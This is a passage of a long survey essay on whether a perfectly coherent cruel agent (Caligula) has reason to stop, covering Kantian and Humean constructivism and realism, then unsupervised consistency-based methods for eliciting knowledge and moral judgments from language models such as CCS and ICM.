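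In *Reason and Respect* (2020), Kenneth Walden argues that to reason is to test your attitudes against other people's perspectives. You must be prepared to let what they think count against you, which you cannot do if you regard them as tools or obstacles. Reasoning therefore depends on mutual respect, and someone who respects nobody cannot reason well even about their own affairs.

Walden's argument departs furthest of all these from consistency, which a person can check alone. He defends this by arguing that private checking gives reason too little authority. If I test my convictions only against my other convictions, I can always ask why the result should bind me, and Brandt asked a similar question about reflective equilibrium. Agreement with people who do not share my assumptions would be better support. But Caligula already consults other perspectives whenever he plans a campaign. Walden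 must show that this commits him to respecting the people he consults, and then to respecting the people in his dungeon, whom he has never wanted to consult.

### Declining to be an agent

David Enoch raised a problem for the whole strategy in a 2006 article, *Agency, Shmagency*. Suppose a Kantian proves that nobody can count as an agent without valuing humanity. A sceptic can reply that he does not care whether he counts as one. He will be a *shmagent*, who is just like an agent except that he lacks what the Kantian has shown agents need. He can still ask why he ought to be an agent, and defining the word gives him no reason to be one.

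The usual reply is that nobody can really decline to be an agent. A person can decide from outside chess whether to play, and if he quits he no longer has any reason to protect his king, but he can't decide anything from outside agency. Luca Ferrero pointed out in 2009 that someone who asks whether he has reason to be an agent is already exercising agency, because he is weighing reasons.

Enoch accepts that agency may be inescapable in this sense, but denies that this helps the Kantian. Even if you couldn't stop playing chess, you might still have no reason to care about winning. He thinks the Kantian needs the premise that we have *reason* to be agents, and that premise looks like one of the independent truths about reasons that Kantians wanted to avoid.

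Ferrero's reply is fairly convincing if being an agent requires very little. Someone who asks for a reason shows that he cares about reasons, and it would be odd for him to add that he doesn't care whether his plans make sense. The reply is much less convincing if being an agent requires valuing everyone's humanity, since a person can ask for reasons without showing any sign that he values it. Caligula doesn't need to call himself a shmagent, because he deliberates, makes plans and carries them out. If a Kantian tells him that real agents also respect other people's humanity, he can ask what part of being an agent he has failed at.

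## Street's acceptance of the coherent Caligula, and her critics (2008 to the present)

Kantians try to show that Caligula has overlooked something he is already committed to. Sharon Street thinks their arguments fail, and she accepts the consequence that he has conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. Since 2008, her critics have argued that no theory with this consequence can be right. Some are realists, and others are constructivists who hope to avoid this consequence.

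### Street's test

In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Street proposed that a consideration is a reason for an agent if the judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that agent's other judgments about reasons.

Suppose you judge that you have conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and that flying is the only way to get there. According to Street, you cannot also judge, while thinking clearly about all this, that you have no reason at all to board a plane. If you said so, you would show that you had never really judged that you must get to Rome.

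Now suppose a rail strike has made flying the only way to get to Rome, and you haven't heard about it. You still have a reason to board the plane, because that reason follows from your judgment about Rome and the facts. If you denied this, you would be wrong by your own standards, as Laura was when she ordered the endangered tuna. Likewise, if Caligula judges that he must torture a certain prisoner, and doesn't know that the only key to the cell is in Ostia, he has a reason to send for it, but the test gives him no reason to let the prisoner go.

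Judgments can also conflict. The philosopher Selim Berker gives an example in *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She has a fatal allergy to peanuts and does not know that the chili contains them. If each judgment simply gave her conclusive reason to do whatever it required, Beth would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and not to eat it.

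Street resolves the conflict in favour of the deeper judgment. Depth depends on how strongly Beth holds a judgment and how close it lies to the centre of her web of judgments. Her wish for a long life supports most of her other plans, so she should leave the chili.

The same rule can favour cruelty. Imagine an emperor, less coherent than Caligula, who judges that he must torture his captives and also that he must obey his mother, who has begged him to spare them. Under the rule, he should follow whichever commitment is deeper, so if that is cruelty, he would be mistaken to spare them.

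### Whether the test is purely formal

Street presents her theory as a description of what valuing is and denies that it relies on any view about what people should do. Berker argues that the theory relies on substantive assumptions at two points.

The first is the step from what an agent has reason to do by her own lights to what she really has reason to do. Suppose Anna judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and flying is the only way. By Anna's lights, Ben then has a reason to board a plane. But nobody would conclude that Ben really has one, since Anna may be wrong about him. The step looks safer when Anna judges her own reasons. Berker does not deny that its conclusion is true in that case, but he argues that the nature of judging cannot guarantee it. We accept it because we already find it plausible that people's reasons depend on their own judgments.

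The second is the rule about depth, which Street says does not favour any particular value. In her view, the rule reflects that we are asking about Beth's own reasons, and that Beth is, in an important sense, to be identified with her strongest and most central values. Berker answers that we still need some ground for thinking that a person's identity settles her reasons.

This weakens Street's claim to be neutral. A realist who says that agony gives everyone a reason relies on an intuition about reasons, and if Berker is right, so does Street. Caligula is no less coherent, though, and he has no conflicts for depth to settle.

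Another objection concerns people who are less coherent than Caligula. Critics often complain that constructivism gives some agents too many reasons and others too few. It may imply, for example, that someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child has none. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adds a case in which an agent has too few reasons because she is confused.

You are in a café, and you judge both that you ought to choose soup over salad and that you ought to choose salad over soup, knowing that you can't have both. Street holds that when someone knowingly makes contradictory judgments, neither is a genuine judgment, so neither can give them a reason. You can't settle the conflict by which judgment you hold more deeply, because you hold both weakly and equally. You therefore seem to have no reason to choose either dish, although both are tasty, cheap and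 filling.

Street might appeal to your earlier judgment that you ought to have lunch. But neither dish is *necessary* for lunch, so the rule from the Rome example gives you at most a reason to have one or the other. Under a stronger rule, you would have a reason to take any *sufficient* means to your end. That would give you a reason to have the soup, but it would also give a hungry person a reason to kill herself, since death would end her hunger. Most people deeply judge that they have no such reason, and Street's theory gives deep judgments priority.

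The choice of soup is trivial, but a jailer could be torn in the same way between sparing a prisoner and torturing him, with no deeper judgment to decide between them. He would then have no reason to spare the prisoner, while Caligula, who has no doubts, would have every reason to torture his own prisoner.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Caligula is one of several coherent eccentrics whom philosophers have used against theories like Street's. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Philippa Foot discussed the idea that someone might think it good to clasp his hands three times an hour.

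In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a man who cares about his pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he never cares about those he will have on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He knows that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in the calendar. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but it contains no contradiction.

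Street defended such characters in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She argued that we react to a short description and fill in the rest from people we know, who are never fully coherent. A real man who spent his life counting blades of grass might also be lonely or wish he could stop, which would give him reasons of his own to do something else. The coherent grass-counter has no such wishes. Once we describe him in full, he is much stranger than he first seemed, and our intuitions about ordinary people may not apply to him.

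Street distinguished two ways of completing Parfit's story. In the first, the man is indifferent to Tuesday's pain only before Tuesday comes. When it arrives, he cares as much as anyone and tries to escape the operation he scheduled on Monday. He is almost like two people in conflict, so part of what disturbs us may be that one is mistreating the other.

In the second, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is also indifferent on Tuesday itself. Through some oddity of his evolution, he feels a calm detachment from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking on hot coals. He does not suffer from it in the ordinary way, so his choice looks less irrational.

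Richard Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy is not the kind of person Parfit had in mind. If Indy were in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preferences may therefore depend on how the pain feels rather than on which day it is. Chappell proposes a third man, whose indifference depends on his belief about the date.

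| | Attitude to next Tuesday's pain | Attitude when the pain comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Parfit's man** | Does not care | Cares, and wants it to stop |
| **Indy** | Does not care | Feels detached, whatever he believes about the date |
| **Chappell's man** | Does not care | Does not care, unless he thinks it is another day |

Chappell then offers Indy a choice. A machine will either give him the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday, or give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

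Street's test appears to support a man who really is indifferent and chooses Tuesday. He will beg for the machine to stop, but only because he is wrong about the date, and the test uses the true facts, as it did with Beth's peanuts. This answer is consistent but hard to believe of a man in agony. Anyone who thinks he had a reason to choose Wednesday has to find that reason outside his judgments.

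### Reasons given by agony

In *Responses*, which answers critics of his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit argues that we have a reason now to want to avoid future agony because, if we were in agony, we would be having sensations that we intensely dislike. His main complaint about theories that base all reasons on present desires is that, even if everyone wanted to avoid future agony, these theories would still imply that the nature of agony gives nobody a reason to want this. This complaint is not about the advice such theories give to eccentrics, so describing the eccentrics more fully does not answer it.

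Julia Markovits suggested that coherence could supply the missing reason, because a desire is justified when it belongs to a coherent web of desires. Parfit replied that coherence works differently for desires and beliefs. When beliefs conflict, at least one must be false, whereas conflicting desires merely can't all be satisfied. If you want to save one person's life and another person's sight, and can't do both, neither desire is any less rational. A wish to avoid agony also does not seem to need support from your other wishes.

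Parfit's account of the reason does include an attitude, the dislike we would feel at the time. Indy feels no such dislike on Tuesdays, so Parfit and Street could agree that he has no reason of this kind to fear pain on those days. They disagree about a man who will hate the pain when it comes but does not care about it yet.

Julia Driver, another Humean constructivist, thinks the badness of pain consists only in how we respond to it. She finds the claim that pain is bad somewhat arbitrary if nobody can explain why it is bad. Parfit answered that the most basic truths have no further explanation. He argued that even if we can't explain why no statement can be both wholly true and wholly false, this casts no serious doubt on that claim.

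Parfit's argument about agony applies first to a person's own future, which Caligula may look after very well. Extending the argument to his victims requires a further premise, such as Nagel's claim that their pain matters for the same reason as his. Parfit also accepted a stronger claim about the victims directly, saying he did not see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong.

### What accepting Caligula involves

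Street treats Caligula like the other eccentrics. A real emperor who enjoyed torture would probably also want affection, fear revenge or feel some pity, and any of these might give him a reason to stop. The coherent Caligula has no attitude that would give him one. He is more like a visitor from another species who happens to look like a wicked Roman. Much of our confidence that he has a reason to stop may come from picturing a real emperor instead.

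Street concludes that what matters is contingent. If human beings have similar reasons, this is because they have similar starting values and live in similar circumstances, and both could have been different.

Street's position does not require anyone to approve of Caligula, because whether an act is morally wrong is a separate question from whether a particular agent has reason, overall, to avoid it. Someone who eats peas with a knife breaks a rule of etiquette whether or not he has any reason to care about etiquette. Similarly, Caligula can be cruel and immoral even if nothing he values gives him a reason to be otherwise. Many people will find this unsatisfying because they think everyone has reason to be moral. Street has to give up that part of the ordinary view, or at least its application to every possible agent.

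The rest of us also still have reasons to stop Caligula, even if he acts on good reasons of his own. Barros, who defends a modified version of Street's theory, explains that whether we have reason to stop him depends on our own values, because we would be the ones acting. By the same argument, Caligula has reason to resist us.

Blaming Caligula would achieve less. Blame can sometimes give a person a new reason to change if he wants the respect of those who blame him, but Caligula doesn't, so blaming him could only reaffirm our values to one another. Barros compares our position to what P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude, in which you may fight or even negotiate with someone but cannot reason with him.

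### Contradicting Caligula

If Caligula's judgment is true for him, we may seem unable to contradict it. Some relativists accept that we can't, because they think "wrong" works like "today". If you say "today is sunny" on Monday and a friend says "today is not sunny" on Tuesday, you haven't disagreed. On this account, when you say "torture is wrong", you mean that it is wrong by your standards, and Caligula could agree that it is.

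Barros prefers non-indexical contextualism, the view that "torture is wrong" expresses the same claim whoever says it, but the speaker's standards determine whether it is true. On this view, you and Caligula contradict each other, although neither of you has made a mistake.

Paul Boghossian argues that such a position is incoherent. If you judge that torture is wrong, you must judge the denial of that claim false, and then you must think anyone who asserts the denial is mistaken. Barros accepts the first part of the argument in one reply. You can call Caligula's claim false, since you apply your own standards when you use that word, but you can also call it *accurate*, meaning true by the standards of the person who made it.

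This removes the inconsistency but offers little support to someone who thinks Caligula has gone wrong, because calling his claim "accurate" means only that it fits his own outlook. John MacFarlane's rival theory offers somewhat more support, since whoever assesses the two claims applies a single standard to both and can never find both accurate. Barros rejects MacFarlane's theory partly because constructivists assess agents from the agents' own standpoint.

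Barros also cites experiments in which people were more willing to say that neither side in a moral dispute was wrong when the sides came from very different cultures. He thinks constructivism can explain this, because distant people interfere less with what we value. These results offer Street some support against the charge that ordinary moral talk assumes realism. But many participants still said that at least one side had to be wrong, and Barros does not claim that anyone has asked people about a perfectly coherent Caligula.

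### The search for values that everyone shares

Some constructivists want to hold that reasons depend on attitudes without accepting Street's conclusion about Caligula. Dale Dorsey (2018) begins with a woman taking her child to school. The obvious reason to do this is that it is good for the child, and it would be bizarre to deny that this is a reason because she doesn't value the child's well-being. Dorsey concludes that all human beings share a common core of reasons, such as reasons to prevent harm and to care for the sick.

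These reasons come from humanity's shared evaluative nature, not from each individual's values. Dorsey models the idea on David Hume's theory of taste, in which a person can be wrong about beauty if his reactions differ from those natural to humans. A human Caligula would therefore have a reason not to torture, whatever he valued. Dorsey is more hesitant about a being with an entirely alien nature.

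Barros objects that what most people value does not show what an exceptional person ought to value. If Caligula wants to live among other people, he may have a reason to respect their values, but that reason depends on his own desire. Dorsey replies that these values are more than a statistical pattern, since our social world would be unrecognisable without them. That may be true if everybody abandoned them, but one cruel man would not make the social world unrecognisable. And if most people did come to enjoy cruelty, the common core might change to include it.

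Driver argues that certain reasons apply to all social beings because they follow from the point of view such beings take when they evaluate things. She accepts that this makes these reasons contingent, but not that it makes them arbitrary in a worrying way. Caligula is social in the sense that he depends on cooks and guards, but this is not enough for Driver's argument, because he might evaluate everyone only by their usefulness to him.

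In *Sentimentalist Normative Constructivism*, Vogelmann (2026) tries to derive a moral requirement with an argument that applies only to agents who judge others in terms of virtue and vice, and whose judgments reflect their feelings about those people.

Suppose such an agent values her own interests and cares nothing for anyone else's. When she can gain by harming someone, she judges that she has a decisive reason to do it. Vogelmann holds that this commits her to thinking a perfectly virtuous person in her position would do the same. But she sees people who harm *her* for gain as vicious, so she must regard people who harm others for gain as both virtuous and vicious. To remove the conflict while still valuing her own interests, she has to accept at least some reason not to harm other people, a requirement Vogelmann calls weak reciprocity.

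The argument resembles Hare's treatment of the debtor and has similar limits. It works against someone who resents being treated as he treats others, but not against a Caligula who never thinks about virtue, or one who admires a skilled torturer even when he is the victim. The Caligula whose only policy is to maximize suffering may escape it most easily, because he can regard every effective torturer, including himself, as virtuous. Vogelmann does not claim that the argument reaches every possible agent. Even those it does reach may have stronger reasons to harm others than not to.

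### What realism can and cannot add

Realists can say what these constructivists want to say without having to find support for it in Caligula's own outlook. Ronald Dworkin thought this was a strong reason to be a realist. He argued that we are surer that torturing people for fun is always wrong, whatever the torturer's attitudes, than we are of any philosophical theory that implies otherwise. We would lose more by giving up that conviction than by accepting that there are objective moral truths.

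Street thinks realism has a worse consequence than this. The argument, as given in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, begins from the fact that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. The realist must explain how that influence is related to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched the truth, so we probably know very little about what we should do. If selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truth, the realist must defend this as a scientific hypothesis. But a simpler hypothesis explains our values equally well: parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they ought to care.

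Street also compares the realist to someone who insists, before hearing the result, that she has won the New York Lottery. There are countless coherent systems of values, including those of Caligula and the grass-counter. A realist thinks that hers is at or near the true one, but all she can say in its favour is that it seems true to her, just as Caligula's would seem true to him.

Chappell answers that we assign every lottery ticket the same probability because each has the same chance of winning, and we have no similar reason to assign every system of values the same probability. Suppose there are 1,000 coherent systems. Treating them equally would give each a probability of 0.001. A realist might instead give a total probability of 0.99 to the systems on which pain is bad, and the laws of probability allow this. If Street says that the realist *ought* to treat the systems equally, whatever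 the realist's own standards imply, Street is relying on the kind of independent truth that she rejects.

This is a good reply to the lottery argument, but Caligula can use it too. He can assign a probability of 0.99 to the systems on which other people's pain is good, and he will be just as consistent. Chappell accepts that the two outlooks have the same form. He thinks Caligula's is wrong in substance, and that we were lucky to acquire a better one.

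Street has claimed that constructivism follows from every possible standpoint, so even realists are committed to it. Guardo argues that this conflicts with her view that reasons for belief also depend on the believer's standpoint. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually follows the evidence but rejects any conclusion that would make her severely depressed. She would be severely depressed to think that she knows almost nothing about what she should do, so the evolutionary argument gives her no reason to abandon realism. Guardo thinks the argument still works against actual realists, because they accept ordinary standards of evidence. But then Street, too, cannot give every coherent opponent an argument that they must accept.

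Realism adds a claim that Street cannot make. If Parfit was right, Caligula's belief that he has reason to torture is false, and it would still be false if he killed everyone who disagreed.

Realists have no better way to persuade him than Street does. If they tell him that his victims' agony gives him a reason to stop, he can reply that he knows exactly what their agony is like and sees no such reason. None of his other beliefs commits him to agreeing. Parfit could fairly answer that a truth need not convince everyone, and that we may be unable to explain even why two plus two is four. But someone who denied that two plus two is four would soon contradict himself when he counted his change, whereas Caligula can deny that he has a reason to stop without ever contradicting himself. Like Street, a realist who wants him to stop can only try to change what he values or restrain him.

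## Consistency as a training signal without labels (2022 to 2026)

Engineers can change a language model's answers by training it further, usually on answers that people have labeled good or bad. Since 2022, researchers have also tried to replace these labels with the agreement among a model's own judgments. They began with questions of fact, but their results matter for ethics too, because a test of agreement treats "right" and "wrong" much as it treats "true" and "false".

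### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to recover a model's knowledge from its activations, even when its output is false. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps.

1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
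2. Record the model's activations for each statement, and subtract the average for all statements with the same ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" stand out less.
3. Use a small probe to convert the activations into a probability that each statement is true, *p*(x⁺) and *p*(x⁻).
4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions.

Loss = [*p*(x⁺) + *p*(x⁻) − 1]² + min{*p*(x⁺), *p*(x⁻)}²

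The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by outputting one half every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| *p*(x⁺) | *p*(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
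| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive. On the five models that had not already been trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

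CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put a list of absurd answers before each question. For a model called UnifiedQA, the list lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd answers may only have distracted the model.

### Swapping "true" and "false"

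The top and bottom rows of the table give opposite answers but have the same loss. When two probabilities add up to 1, swapping "true" and "false" exchanges them, which doesn't change the loss because the formula is symmetric. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups but cannot determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this. To measure accuracy, they tried both ways of naming the groups and reported the better result, so a probe that was wrong about 80% of the questions would have counted as right about 80%.

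With questions of fact, this is easy to fix, since anyone can check whether cats are mammals. But suppose the labels are "right" and "wrong", and a probe puts comforting a child in one group and torturing a prisoner in the other. The loss is the same whichever group we call right. This is the symmetry of the four-judgment example, in which reversing every answer turned the decent outlook into the monstrous one. A person can break the symmetry by labeling torturing the prisoner "wrong", but even that single label is a substantive constraint.

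Burns and colleagues suggested a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes another false statement. Whichever group contains the joined statement must be the false one. This test would expose a probe that swapped "true" and "false", but not Caligula, who uses both words correctly. He thinks it is true that he may torture his prisoners and false that he must feed them, and he agrees that "I may torture them and I must feed them" is false.

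### Arbitrary features

A complete swap is only one of the alternatives. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give *p*(x⁺) = 1 and *p*(x⁻) = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, and a probe that answered every question correctly could not get a lower loss.

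They proved a similar result for less certain probes, after correcting a slight bias in the original formula towards low probabilities. We can take any probe and swap "true" and "false" on any of the questions without changing the loss. A list of 20 moral questions has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and every one of them can have a loss of zero, including Caligula's answers, a saint's, and answers chosen by coin toss.

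The proofs don't show which of these probes training would find. A simple probe can pick up only patterns already present in the activations, and it tends to pick up the most prominent one. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the most prominent pattern need not be the truth. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS no longer distinguished positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, and many of its probes had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

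In a more realistic experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another, Alice was an anti-capitalist who refused to classify any text as about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

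Farquhar and colleagues doubt that further consistency rules would solve the problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many different people believe, and those people's beliefs can satisfy the rules too. This is a particular problem for ethics, because a model that can write convincing dialogue for a cruel emperor may well represent his outlook, and if he is ideally coherent, that outlook contains no contradictions to detect. However, the experiments do not prove that the probes had found Alice's *beliefs*. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word she used matched the word at the end of the prompt.

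Consistency may also have contributed little where CCS did work. A standard statistical method that ignores consistency and looks for the direction in which the activations vary most made much the same predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by changing how it normalises the activations, but accepts that the most prominent feature left after normalisation may not be knowledge.

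### Internal Coherence Maximization

CCS compares each statement only with its own negation. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also compares judgments about different cases. It takes a list of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score.

Score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

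Here α sets how much mutual predictability counts. Each label is hidden in turn, and the pretrained model predicts it from all the other labelled claims. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. If each of four labels has a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the total is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If each has a probability of 0.6, the total is about −2.04, which is worse.

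Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict. The penalty for contradictions prevents this, because two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be true, and two responses cannot each be better than the other.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM uses a search based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

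1. Choose about eight claims, label them at random, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled. The search can also return to an earlier claim.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the best score.
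5. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by *d*, keep it with probability e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>, where *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the search.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 1 when *T* is 2, but only a 14% chance when *T* is 0.5. It therefore becomes more selective as *T* falls during the search.

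The penalty for contradictions has the same weakness as the CCS loss. Reversing every comparison, so that the worse response always counts as better, introduces no contradictions. Mutual predictability can still favour decent labels, because a model may be better at predicting them from one another than at predicting cruel labels from one another. In that case, the preference for decency comes from the model's training text, which Qiu and colleagues identify as the source of the hidden supervision in such methods.

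ICM performed much better than people expected after CCS. Wen and colleagues found that training Llama 3 models on ICM's labels worked as well as training them on the correct labels for checking maths solutions and recognising common misconceptions. It worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. ICM also correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written 80% of the time, compared with an estimated 60% for people.

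They also tried a version of ICM on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 comparisons between responses, and they trained a reward model on these labels to score an assistant's responses during further training. On average, the resulting assistant did as well as one trained with the company's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

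### Concepts the model does not find salient

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not do. They made up a preference for any poem that mentions the sun, then asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model's concept of a good poem had no connection to the sun, so the preference was not *salient* to the model, and no search for coherent labels could recover it.

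Salience offers some protection against bizarre moral outlooks. An ICM search is unlikely to yield the view that people should clasp their hands three times an hour, because few texts treat this as a moral matter. But salience gives less protection against familiar evils, because tyrants, their excuses, and ordinary prejudices are common in the books and websites that models learn from.

The prompt also helps determine which concept the search finds. In the experiment on responses, each claim stated that one response was "more helpful and harmless" than the other, so the researchers named the concept and the model supplied its content. If the claims had instead stated that Caligula would enjoy one response more, the same algorithm could presumably have searched for coherent labels for his tastes.

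Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that naming a concept in the prompt does not always lead a method to find it. One of their datasets labeled political statements for both factual accuracy and political leaning, which were unrelated. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods still sorted the statements by political leaning, which was more salient to the model. Similarly, a search for moral labels might find politeness or party loyalty instead.

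Canavan and colleagues replaced ICM with a procedure that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples based on its previous labels. Earlier work had found this procedure's labels about as accurate as ICM's, but the result applies to ICM only indirectly. The researchers also tried combining several predictors and adding correct labels for easier questions. Both helped in some cases, but neither did so reliably.

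### Moral judgments without labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to ethics. It used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. These were *base* models, which have learned from text but have not been trained further to behave as assistants.

One test used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgments on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." ICM's labels agreed with the human judgments at least 81% of the time for every model. They agreed more often than labels from the chat versions of the same models, and at least as often as labels from models trained on human labels.

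The researchers also used 1,024 items from each of four parts of the ETHICS benchmark. The gains were large for everyday moral judgments and smaller for the utilitarian part.

| Model | Commonsense morality, before and after ICM | Utilitarian items, before and after ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

For the smaller Llama model, accuracy on questions of duty and justice rose from about 58% to 80%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that utilitarian items are harder because they involve weighing consequences for different people. In their own example, the question is whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother was more pleasant when he giggled each time or when the game tired him out enough to nap. This comparison is subtle but requires little weighing of one person's interests against another's, which makes their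 explanation doubtful.

Their third test combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "poor people have the right to own property". On average, the base models got 11.97% of the claims wrong and the chat models 9.85%. With ICM, the error rate was 4.1%. The improvement was smallest for claims about religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

This is partly a test of universalizability, because the same right appears with a different group each time. But it also sets a substantive standard, because the models must affirm the rights. A tyrant who denied every right to all 213 groups would treat them alike and still fail completely. Some of the errors may not be moral ones. Someone who denies that refugees have a certain right may be describing the law where they live, and all the models did much better when the claims said that people *should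 have* a right instead of that they *have* it.

In a final experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank items and trained a reward model on those labels. That model then labelled the rest of the about 199,000 items. A second reward model, trained on all the labels, agreed with human judgments between 71.3% and 75.4% of the time, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with ICM's reward model won 71.7% of direct comparisons with one trained on human labels.

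### Agreement with people as the measure of success

These results are good evidence that base models have learned a great deal about ordinary moral opinion. They are much weaker evidence that coherence leads to good values, because Alizadeh and colleagues measured success by agreement with human labels. ETHICS also excludes items on which its annotators disagreed too much. The remaining items are mostly uncontroversial, and uncontroversial opinions should be the easiest for a model trained on human text to predict.

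No one looked for an equally coherent rival outlook either. The researchers could have started the search from eight cruel labels to see where it ended. They could also have reversed all the final labels and compared the scores of the two sets. If the reversed labels had scored nearly as well, this would have shown that the search reached the decent outlook because of where it started, or because of small differences in the probabilities the model assigned. If they had scored far worse, we would know that this model strongly favours decent answers, though a model trained on other text might not.

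Another simple control, prompting the base model with randomly labeled examples, would help show how much of the improvement came from coherence, since a base model may do better just from seeing what the task looks like. Canavan and colleagues included this control. Alizadeh and colleagues compared ICM with human labels and with prompts that contained no examples, so some of the improvement over the base models could come from seeing examples of the task.

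### Rewording and coherence across cases

People use "consistency training" to mean training a model either to give the same answer when a question is reworded or to give answers to different questions that fit together. A model can succeed at the first without improving at all on the second.

Suppose we ask ten yes-or-no moral questions in five wordings each. A model that never changes its answer when the wording changes can still answer the ten questions in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. It may condemn torturing captives and approve of torturing subjects, however we phrase either question, because nothing in the training connects the two. ICM does connect them, since the label on one case affects how predictable the label on the other is.

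After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model, its answers depended less on the order of the options but still favored whoever described a quarrel.

The contradictions that Nokhiz and colleagues counted fall in between, because their questions about the same situation stressed different considerations. In one scenario, you tell your dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. One question stresses the duty never to deceive her, and another stresses the duty to protect her from needless harm. Both appeal to duty, so a model that reasons about duties consistently should give compatible answers.

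Their highest contradiction rate, 78%, comes from this scenario, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted when the questions appealed to duty. Across all four scenarios and three models, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted for questions about duty, 7 of 36 for questions about consequences and 3 of 36 for questions about character.

Even these figures may be too high, because Nokhiz and colleagues define conflict broadly. In one of their examples, a model's first answer was that the morality of the lie depends on its motives and consequences, and a later answer was that it depends on weighing honesty against the harm to the mother. They counted this as an inconsistency because the two answers differ in meaning, though a sensible person could accept both. On the other hand, a model can avoid contradictions by giving vague answers. Llama's answer to a question about dismissing a remorseful employee was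 that it might depend on the company's values, which is compatible with almost any verdict.

Nokhiz and colleagues conclude that a model should be coherent before anyone asks whether its values are good. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what its values are, since a model whose answers change with every question has no stable outlook to assess. But making a model more coherent could make a bad outlook more stable.

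### Alignment as reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Matthew Brophy suggests a way to restore moral content. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, he compares the usual stages of training with Rawls's method.

| In reflective equilibrium | In training a language model |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered moral reactions | Text from books and the internet |
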